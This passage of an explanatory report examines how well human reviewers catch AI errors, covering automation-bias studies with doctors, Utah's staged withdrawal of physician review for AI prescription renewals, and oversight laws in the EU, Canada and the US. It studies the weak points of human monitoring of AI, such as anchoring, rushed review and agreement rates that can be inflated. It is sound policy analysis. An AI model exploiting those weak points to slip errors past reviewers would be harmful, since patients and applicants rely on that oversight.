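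The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with the faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Since half of the second group's advice was sound, scores on the three faulty cases probably fell by about twice as much. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether doctors would be better off without a model that is sometimes wrong. A published reply raises a different objection, that bad advice from a colleague also misleads doctors. This is probably true, and the trial can't rule it out, because nobody received the faulty advice from a person. But a doctor can ask a colleague what they noticed about the patient, and learns over the years whose judgement to trust. A faulty model may also mislead every doctor in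 a hospital in the same way. The reply is a good defence of the doctors, who may be no more gullible with machines than with people. But it also suggests that people generally struggle to reject plausible advice, which is a reason to doubt that human reviewers will catch a model's errors.

Doctors sometimes make the same wrong diagnosis as a model without seeing its suggestion. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors conduct 260 simulated consultations, some with a commercial AI assistant and some without. When the assistant was wrong, its suggestion matched 55.8% of the doctors' first diagnoses if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not. The difference was not statistically significant, though the study was small. The assistant raised the share of all cases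 in which the doctors listed a correct diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. The study was linked to the assistant's manufacturer. It also barred the doctors from looking anything up, with or without the assistant, which probably made the assistant look more useful than it would be in a real clinic.

Warnings about specific answers may work better than general training. In a follow-up posted in June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training each received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with errors in three. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green rating of each recommendation. Three language models from different families produced the ratings. The group that saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher (95%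 confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The result is promising, but the trial can't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the test score. The result may also overstate how well the ratings would work in practice, because the researchers planted the errors and other models had a good chance of disagreeing with them. A model's own errors tend to occur in difficult cases, where other models may make the same mistake and give it a green light.

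Experience seems to offer some protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors read brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 23% of scans unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63%. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a similar pattern, but in only one AI draft, reviewed by six doctors. The draft described a splint that nobody had applied, and only the least experienced doctor left the error in.

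Doctors who learn their job with AI from the start may not gain the experience they need to catch its errors. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% of unassisted colonoscopies afterwards. It was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. If AI use did cause it, using a model gradually erodes the skills reviewers need to catch its mistakes.

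### Does an explanation help?

A reviewer might catch more errors if the model explained its answer. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In the study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three forms.

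| Form of the advice | Model's diagnosis correct | Doctors' gain over no AI | Doctors who gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

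Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this only weakly, because doctors repeated a wrong diagnosis about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. Part of the gain may have come from better advice, since the model was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it did not. The reasoning still had an advantage after adjusting for whether the model was right. It had no significant advantage in an analysis limited to cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, but that analysis left out some cases where the advice could have made the most difference.

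When the model's first choice was wrong, most doctors who saw its ranked list still gave that choice as their diagnosis. This is surprising, because doctors are supposed to consider several possible diagnoses and a list should encourage that. The result comes from only seven cases, but a clinic that shows doctors a ranked list should check whether they read past the first diagnosis.

An AI tool's explanations can be more dangerous for people with less expertise. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, judged skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. Among the public, the explanations improved accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Bad advice didn't reduce the doctors' accuracy,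 but medical students deferred to it more than experienced doctors did. Digital Health Insights adds that explanations didn't make doctors significantly more accurate, but did bring their confidence closer to their accuracy.

Even the doctors deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own opinion, especially if it came with an explanation. An asylum caseworker with 11 months in the job may be more like the students than the doctors, and usually reads the summary before deciding.

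### Hotline workers who overrode a faulty score

Some reviewers catch a machine's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide whether each call needs an investigation. Starting in August 2016, a statistical tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records such as a family's previous contact with child services. If the tool predicted a very high risk that a child would end up in care, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

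Because of a technical fault, the tool sometimes calculated scores from wrong data, often by treating a family's history as zero. The researchers later calculated the correct scores. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher than the displayed one, and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families in the first group, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers had been right.

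Workers were less successful at catching errors when the score was too high. They sent forward 66% of all calls the tool marked for mandatory investigation. They did somewhat better with the calls it had marked by mistake, but still sent 57% of those forward.

The workers had heard the call, which the score did not take into account. They could also open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and they had time to check the records and were free to disagree with the score. If the caller described something alarming and the records showed three earlier investigations, a low score wasn't a good enough reason to close the case, even for a worker who didn't realise the tool was broken.

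De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't test which of these advantages mattered most, because they were studying decisions the workers had already made. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, and a number between 1 and 20 is easier to set aside than a page of prose. The tool didn't explain its scores. The researchers suspect that if it had shown a digest of the family's history, which is what a language model's summary provides, workers might have trusted the digest and not opened the records.

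### The case against relying on oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policies and argues that such rules can do more harm than good. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having someone approve each result. Others let officials override the machine, but US judges given risk scores have often used that discretion to detain people the tool recommended releasing, and have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In the formula, *f* can be much higher for one group than for another.

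A third group of policies calls for "meaningful" oversight, in which the reviewer understands the system and weighs all the evidence. Green objects that explanations often increase people's trust in wrong answers, and that automation bias persists after training. Checking a prediction can also be harder than making one. Agencies usually adopt a tool because it performs better than their staff, yet they rely on the same staff to find its mistakes.

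Green's larger concern is that these rules make flawed tools look safe. An agency can answer complaints about a tool's accuracy by saying that a person makes the final decision, and can blame that person when something goes wrong (the section on accountability covers this). Green's main example is the Loomis ruling that a risk score may inform a sentence but not determine it. The score is useful only if it sometimes changes a sentence, and when it does, the court's worries about its accuracy remain despite the judge's discretion.

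Instead of letting machines decide alone, Green would require an agency to first justify in writing why it should use the tool at all, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the tool without approval.

This is a strong argument against assuming that a reviewer makes a tool safe, but a weaker one for concluding that reviewers can't. Green mentions the hotline workers as an exception, and accepts that better designs can improve results, such as having people make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's. The hotline also shows what an agency would have to provide. But some tools shouldn't be used even with good review. Green's example is face recognition by police, which critics oppose even when it is accurate because it expands surveillance.

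### Conditions for effective review

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) cite four requirements for an effective reviewer in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. The person must be able to change the result, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of their own actions (not exhausted, for example), and want to do the job properly. An office can control a reviewer's working conditions, though it has little influence over their character.

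The reviewer should form an independent judgement before seeing the model's. The skin experiment supports this, as does the earlier finding that product summaries anchored the opinions of people who read them first. A caseworker could read the asylum transcript, write down a provisional view and the main reasons for it, and only then open the summary. This gives up much of the time the summary was supposed to save. An office could instead have the model look for gaps in a draft that a person has already written, as UK immigration judges may do with Copilot.

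The reviewer also needs the source record, because reading the summary alone won't show what it omits. The record must be easy to consult, not just formally available. Hotline workers could look up a family's history, whereas Home Office caseworkers had summaries without page references. Page references make invented details quick to check, but finding omissions still requires reading the record.

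Checking a model's output takes time. Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to focus on borderline answers or the AI's known weaknesses. That may be sensible for exam marks, but a reviewer who checked asylum summaries this way could miss an error stated without any hedging about an apparently simple claim.

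Hurried reviewers may also leave in errors that they would not have made themselves. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, junior doctors edited summaries of hospital stays and made over 20% fewer changes to the model's drafts than to doctors' drafts. The model's edited drafts were more complete, but senior doctors judged that they contained slightly more made-up content, most of it minor.

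Reviewers need more than formal permission to disagree with a model. The judge in *H. C. v. Contreras* had full authority and a warning from the mother's lawyer, and still adopted the false passage. Caseworkers have less power than a judge and more to lose. If accepting a recommendation takes one click, and rejecting it takes a form, a meeting and ten minutes they need to meet the day's target, most will learn to accept. The hotline required a supervisor's approval for some overrides and workers still made them, so a modest hurdle doesn't necessarily stop them. Managers should still check what happens to staff who disagree often and turn out to be right.

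Finally, the office needs to measure *d* and *f* by giving reviewers a mix of outputs it knows to be right and wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. An agency can't establish that by counting signatures. The wrong outputs should resemble the model's real mistakes, including omissions, and staff must remove all test cases before they affect anyone. The tests might also keep reviewers alert by making errors more common, although the labelling experiments suggest this would also raise false alarms.

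Such a test has to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors and wrongly overturn 10 of 500 correct outputs. The estimated rates are 60% and 2%, as in the opening example, but the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%, and the true rate of wrongful overturning anywhere from 1% to nearly 4%. Depending on the true rates, review would start to improve accuracy at a model error rate as low as 1.4% or as high as almost 7%. If the model is wrong 3% of the time, the office still wouldn't know whether its reviewers were helping.

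A family court can test whether judges catch errors by taking an old file, removing the blood test from the summary, and counting how many judges notice. It can't test them by planting a wrong custody decision, because nobody knows for certain which decisions are wrong.

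## Withdrawing human review in stages

Reviewing every case is expensive, and the benefit shrinks as a model improves. Utah is trying an alternative in medicine, where doctors review all of a system's decisions at first, then fewer as long as they keep agreeing with it.

The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can join a licensing regulator in promising not to enforce certain rules against a company for up to a year at a time. One of those rules allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. In return, the company accepts limits on what its system may do and regularly reports its results.

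### Renewing prescriptions

Doctronic, a telehealth business, was the first medical company to use such an arrangement. It launched its prescription renewals in Utah in January 2026. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

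A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illnesses and any blood tests the patient should have had. If the answers fit medical guidelines, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

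The list covers about 190 common drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances and injections but includes blood thinners such as apixaban, for which a mistaken renewal could contribute to a fatal bleed.

The system must pass the case to a doctor if the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the drug may be causing complications. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one. This is a form of abstention, but it relies partly on written rules instead of the model's confidence in its answer.

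Under the agreement, doctors would reduce their review in three stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor would check each renewal before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the system would send renewals by itself and doctors would check all of them afterwards. After that, doctors would check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Utah's signed agreement on AI prescription renewals sets a single total of 250 patients for doctors' review. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* instead reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The state later dropped the single total, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions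 in that group and with the office's approval.

The new rule is much better. Under the old one, 250 patients spread over 190 drugs averaged little more than one per drug, so the system could have passed the first stage before doctors had reviewed any renewals of a particular blood thinner.

### The first results

In May the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The system referred the other 28% to a doctor, and doctors thought 31% of these referrals were overly cautious.

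Out of 1,000 requests, this means the system and the doctor both approved about 655 renewals, and the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result, for another 65. The rest were referrals, of which 193 were justified and 87 were unnecessary.

Before the launch, Doctronic told the state that its treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of cases. That figure came from 500 urgent-care consultations, but the system's job is to renew long-term prescriptions. The 91% figure is more useful because it comes from those renewals.

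A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved. If we count a renewal as appropriate when either doctor approved it, the agreement rate rises to 97%. This method favours the system because the second doctor did not review the renewals that the first had approved, so the rate could not fall.

Out of every 100 recommendations, the first doctor questioned 9, and both doctors questioned 3. If the second doctor had seen all the recommendations and been as demanding as the first, the second would have questioned about 6 that the first had approved, so both doctors would have approved only 85.

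The two doctors would have agreed with each other in 88 cases (85 approvals and 3 queries), slightly less often than the first doctor agreed with the system. This fits the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presentation, in which officials told the medical licensing board that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other.

That is a respectable result, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The state has since started an independent review. In an earlier status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that after about three months it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. It also had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had planned to measure most of them later.

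### The licensing board objects

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned about the program only after it had started, and on 20 April it asked the state to suspend the program immediately. The board argued that a renewal is a medical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and ask whether the drug still works. Without that check, patients could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

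The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and said that other medical professionals had vetted the plan. They invited the board to examine the results, and complained that 11 of its 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting.

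Full review was a good reason not to stop the program in April, but it didn't resolve the board's concern about what would happen once the review ended. In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

The state removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat, and set up a working group with the board. But the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) from June record one member, James Sutton, objecting that the discussion had begun with "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this".

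Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, considers most of the drugs Doctronic handles low-risk but warns that approving one use of AI quickly leads to many more (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Stanford Law School). The state has since asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

### First-time prescriptions for acne

In October 2026, Utah went beyond renewals and let software from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatment to new patients. The patient photographs their face from five angles and fills in a medical history. The software scores the acne and chooses from eight creams and other topical drugs. It can't prescribe pills, and under what the state calls "hard stops", it must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne.

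Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) and HealthDay (2026) describe how the review works:

1. Two doctors must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. For the next 400 patients, the software sends the prescription itself and doctors review every case afterwards, once a week.
3. After 500 patients, doctors review at least 10% of cases each month.

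To advance to the next stage, the software must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and miss no hard stops. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also requires companies in such pilots to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which doctors go back to reviewing every case. Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its plan, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

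Doctronic's original agreement listed how often the system matched doctors as a benchmark but set no minimum. A third company, Legion Health, renews psychiatric prescriptions and has a stricter standard than Nolla. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, it needs more than 98% agreement with doctors on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fall short of both companies' standards, and its 97% rate, based on a more generous measure, would meet only Nolla's.

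Another new pilot involves diagnosis. Expect Fitness treats women with pelvic floor problems, and its software assigns diagnosis codes based on their answers to a questionnaire. The software then uses the codes to draft an exercise plan, which a physical therapist reviews in the first stage. A therapist who checks only whether the exercises suit the codes could miss a wrong code.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it is less willing to test uses where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. By that rule, acne cream is a sensible place to start. But John Whyte of the American Medical Association doubts that any AI tool can meet the standard needed to practise medicine alone.

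### What a few hundred cases can prove

Suppose doctors agree with Nolla's software in exactly 95 of the first 100 cases. The 95% confidence interval for the true disagreement rate, which the state would see only after many thousands of cases, would run from about 2% to 11%. Software with a true disagreement rate of 8% would have about an 18% chance of passing this test by luck, and software with a rate of 4%, which deserves to pass, would have about a 21% chance of failing.

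Serious harm is rarer than disagreement, so ruling it out takes many more cases. If each prescription causes serious harm with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. If none of Nolla's first 500 patients suffers serious harm, the state can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.6%, or 6 in 1,000 patients.

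That isn't very worrying for acne creams. Their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and some are already available without a prescription. We know more about their safety from past experience than we could learn from 500 new patients. But 6 serious injuries per 1,000 renewals would be unacceptable for a blood thinner, and 500 renewals without a serious injury would not rule out that rate.

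The calculation is also valid only if the state hears about every serious injury. A doctor whose patient renews a drug through Doctronic gets no alert, although the renewal appears in the pharmacy database (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). If the patient later has a bleed, the doctor may not realise that software renewed the drug and may never tell the state.

Monthly checks can also miss rare faults. Suppose an update makes the software mishandle 1 case in 200. Reviewers would need to check about 600 random cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mishandled case. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and doctors checked 10%, 600 checks would take six months, and about 30 patients would have received a faulty prescription by then. If reviewers recognised only 60% of the faults they saw, they would need about 1,000 checks, or ten months, to have the same chance of recognising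 at least one.

A state could shorten this delay without reviewing every case by checking more cases after each software update and more prescriptions for the riskiest drugs. Reviewing a fixed 10% of all cases means mostly checking prescriptions for the most common drugs, which may already be the best understood.

The requirement to miss no hard stops is good, but the first 100 patients may include very few. If there are two, software that misses 30% of hard stops has a 49% chance of catching both. The state can test this much better by running hundreds of invented patients through the software. The state says independent auditors will stress-test the systems' safeguards this way.

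A test result is also weak evidence about a system that the company has since changed. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many referrals its doctors found too cautious. The extra approvals would come from cases the system now refers to doctors, where mistakes are probably more common than in the cases it already approves. The state isn't rushing to make the system less cautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. If it allows the change, doctors should go back to reviewing the extra approvals before the prescriptions go out.

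### When the doctor sees the same incomplete record

Even a very large sample measures only how often doctors agree with the system. Suppose a woman with diabetes wants to renew her metformin. A recent blood test at another clinic showed that her kidneys are failing, which can make the drug dangerous, but nobody has told her the result. The pharmacy database lists her drugs but not her blood tests. She tells the software that she feels fine, so it approves the renewal, and a doctor who reads the same answers approves it too.

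The state would count this as agreement. If 3% of patients had a hidden result like hers, the system and the doctors could agree in every case and still be wrong in 3% of them.

According to TechTarget, Doctronic's reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. The doctors who wanted a lab result may have been the most careful, but their requests lowered the system's agreement rate. A company could raise that rate by hiring doctors who ask fewer questions. The rate may also be too high because reviewers see the system's recommendation before they decide, which tends to influence them.

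High agreement between software and doctors can mean only that most cases are easy. If doctors would approve 95% of requests, software that approved every request would reach 95% agreement without assessing any patient.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges the problem of missing records in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It accepts that lab results and new diagnoses matter most in the care of long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's renewals are for. But it also notes that ordinary renewals are often approved with no more information. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at each patient's recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without asking the prescriber.

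The memo therefore recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records, or offer them a free video appointment, without requiring either. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement could exclude the people who most need an easier way to renew a prescription. Those patients could then go without medication such as blood-pressure pills, which is also dangerous.

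This is a fair argument for accepting some missing information, but the memo is less convincing when it argues that the missing records matter little. That claim depends on the drug list excluding drugs that need routine lab monitoring. Yet the memo also proposes requiring recent blood tests for patients who take chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list, and for those on certain blood thinners.

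To measure correctness more directly, the state could have an independent doctor check a random sample of renewals. The doctor would obtain the full health record, decide without seeing the software's recommendation, and contact the patient a few months later. If 300 such checks found no dangerous renewals, the state could rule out a rate above about 1%. Each check would cost far more than an ordinary review, but the state would learn more about safety from 300 of them than from 1,000 reviews of the same incomplete information.

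### Could courts and asylum offices do the same?

To copy Utah's method, a court or asylum office would need many similar cases and a way to find out soon after each decision whether it was right. It would also have to be able to restore full review before mistakes did permanent damage. Asylum offices have plenty of cases, but they usually don't find out which decisions were right.

Measuring how often a model agrees with caseworkers can favour a less accurate model. In the Home Office's latest internal checks, about 6% of asylum decisions had the wrong outcome. A model that copied every caseworker decision would score 100% for agreement, while one that got every case right would score only about 94% and fail a 95% test like Nolla's.

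An office could instead ask more experienced officials to judge each case, which would remove some careless mistakes. But they would read the same transcript as the model, and if the interviewer never asked about the second visit by armed men, neither the officials nor the model would know about it. Appeals can bring out new evidence, but they mostly challenge refusals and rarely test decisions to grant asylum. They also take far too long to guide a monthly decision about how much review to withdraw.

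Family courts have even less evidence to work with, because no later test can confirm a custody order the way a blood test can confirm a diagnosis. Even if a model agreed with judges as often as judges agree with each other, its decisions might not be good for children.

A bail court could withdraw human review of a model's release decisions in stages and count missed hearings and new arrests at each stage, though it could not test detention decisions in the same way.

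Reviewing decisions after they take effect also suits medicine better than asylum or custody cases. If a weekly check finds that Nolla's software chose the wrong cream, the patient can stop using it. A weekly check can't bring back someone the government has already removed to a dangerous country, and returning a child to the first parent means a second upheaval. A court or asylum office could delay each decision until somebody had reviewed it, but then it would still be reviewing every case.

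The method could work for smaller jobs that have a checkable answer. For example, an official can compare an asylum summary with the interview transcript and count the errors. Specialists rejected 9% of the summaries in the Home Office's pilot, so the summaries would have failed a 95% standard. Under rules like Nolla's, specialists would have kept checking every summary before a caseworker could use it.

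## Which decisions need human review and which should exclude the model

Utah decides how much review to keep based on how each system performs. Most other rules set their requirements in advance. Some depend on whether a person took part in the decision, others on what the system is for, how much harm a mistake could do, or whose words a document is supposed to contain.

### Did a person decide?

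Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's highest court, sets out three exceptions: a contract requires the decision, the person explicitly consents to it, or a law authorises it and protects the person's rights. So a parliament could let a model decide asylum claims alone if it wrote suitable safeguards into the law.

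Even then, the decision can't rest on data about health, religion, political opinions or ethnic origin unless the person explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. This is a serious obstacle in medical diagnosis, which nearly always uses health data, and in immigration, where many asylum claims are about religion or politics. A recital, which helps courts interpret the article, adds that such a decision "should not concern a child". That is a strong reason not to let a model decide where Leo lives.

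In the case, a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The law firm TLT notes that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". It adds that if SCHUFA had won, nobody could have explained the refusal, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person never invokes it.

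An official's signature therefore doesn't prove that the official made the decision. If a tool labelled asylum accounts "low credibility" and caseworkers refused nearly all of those applicants, a court could well treat the label as the decision. The ruling is harder to apply to a summary, which contains no score or verdict. A caseworker may rely on it just as heavily, but a court might find that a summary omitting the second visit by armed men did not evaluate anything about the woman who reported it.

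The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among member states dropped the change, but the wider package was still undecided in July (EDRi, *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not*, 2026).

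### What is the system for?

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their intended purpose. *Annex III*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists high-risk uses, including assessing the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations, helping officials examine asylum applications, helping judges interpret facts and apply the law, and triaging emergency patients. High-risk systems are legal, but their developers and users have extra duties. One of the few uses the Act bans outright in these fields is predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of that person.

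Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system off the high-risk list, because human oversight is already required of high-risk systems, according to a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines on the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch. A system can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the outcome. The exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone.

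The European Commission gives examples in *Law Enforcement*, *Administration of justice and democratic processes* and *Migration, asylum and border control management*. The examples appear to follow the draft guidelines, so they may change.

| Field | High-risk | Exempt or not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Policing | Judging whether a witness is credible, predicting reoffending | Sorting files, linking similar burglaries |
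| Courts | Drafting a decision or its reasons, choosing precedents to fit the facts | Transcripts, timelines of the evidence, improving the style of a judge's own text |
| Asylum and visas | Judging whether a story is plausible, finding discrepancies that affect credibility | Translating interviews, neutral summaries, highlighting word-for-word differences |

The exemption for asylum summaries is hard to defend. The Commission describes an exempt summary as "neutral" and "non-prioritised", but cutting 50 pages to two means giving some facts priority. A system also loses the exemption if it introduces elements that the applicant never stated. But classification depends on what the developer intends, and no developer intends a summariser to do that. If occasional fabrication counts, probably no language model qualifies. If it doesn't, a tool as unreliable as the Home Office's appears to be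 could avoid the high-risk duties (the Act doesn't bind the Home Office itself). The Commission is more cautious about courts, where a tool that summarises the key arguments from a hearing may be high-risk.

The list seems to leave a gap in child protection. It includes models that help a family judge, but has no entry for models that help a social worker write a report for that judge. A social worker used a model this way to write the Australian report that listed a doll among the parents' strengths.

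Under the oversight duty in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this puts too much of the duty on developers and neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. Trained doctors followed wrong advice in the trial described earlier, so making caseworkers aware of automation bias probably won't help much if they still have no time to read the transcript.

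The Act also requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Governments can waive the requirement for policing and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, including medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes it to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. Systems already in use when the duties start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but public authorities must bring theirs into line by 2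 August 2030. An asylum office that adopts a tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

### How much harm could it do?

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts federal systems into four impact levels, based on how serious and lasting the effects of their decisions are likely to be. Systems at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

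This is close to the reasoning behind the referral threshold, because it ties human involvement to how much harm an error would do. But assigning a single level to a whole system can overlook a few very harmful errors. For example, someone refused a visitor visa can apply again the next month, but that may be too late if they are trying to see their dying mother.

US federal agencies follow a White House memorandum of April 2025, which treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems, assess their impact, arrange human oversight and offer a way to appeal. "Principal basis" resembles the EU court's phrase "draws strongly", so a system can count as high-impact even if an official signs the decision. The memorandum doesn't cover state courts or local police, which handle most US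 criminal and custody cases.

In the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Use of AI by Government Healthcare Agencies*, the law professor Diane Hoffmann argues that US impact assessments focus on reducing the risks of AI without first addressing whether the agency should use it at all. She proposes that agencies first examine the interests at stake, the nature of the decision, the technology, the role of people and the legal limits, then seek public comment if they still want to go ahead. Green's proposal, described earlier, would also require agencies to justify a tool before adopting it.

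### Rules that exclude the model

Some courts have banned certain uses of AI regardless of the safeguards. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in India, barred the state's district judges from using AI to reach findings, orders or judgments. They could use approved tools for tasks such as translation, as long as a person checked the result.

Colombia's Constitutional Court made a similar distinction in 2024, in a case about a judge who had asked ChatGPT questions while deciding whether an autistic child should get treatment without paying fees. It held that AI can't replace a judge's reasoning, but found no violation because the judge had reached the decision before consulting the chatbot. That distinction is sensible but hard to verify, since the family had to rely on the judge's account of which came first.

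The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Use of artificial intelligence in IRB proceedings* (2026), in force since September, bars applicants and their lawyers from using AI to draft or rewrite a personal account or witness statement, except to check spelling. They may use AI for legal arguments, but must declare it and name the person who verified the text. The ban exists because evidence should come from a person's own knowledge and experience. By that reasoning, a police officer shouldn't let ChatGPT write the account of why force was necessary. The notice doesn't cover the Board's own members, so it doesn't require them to disclose AI use as applicants must.

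AI companies also set limits. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibited automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including medicine, law, migration and policing. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a qualified professional to review certain legal and medical uses, and prohibited using its models to decide sentences or parole. A company can close a customer's account for breaking these rules, but it usually can't tell whether a caseworker opened the transcript before signing the decision.

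### Approving without refusing

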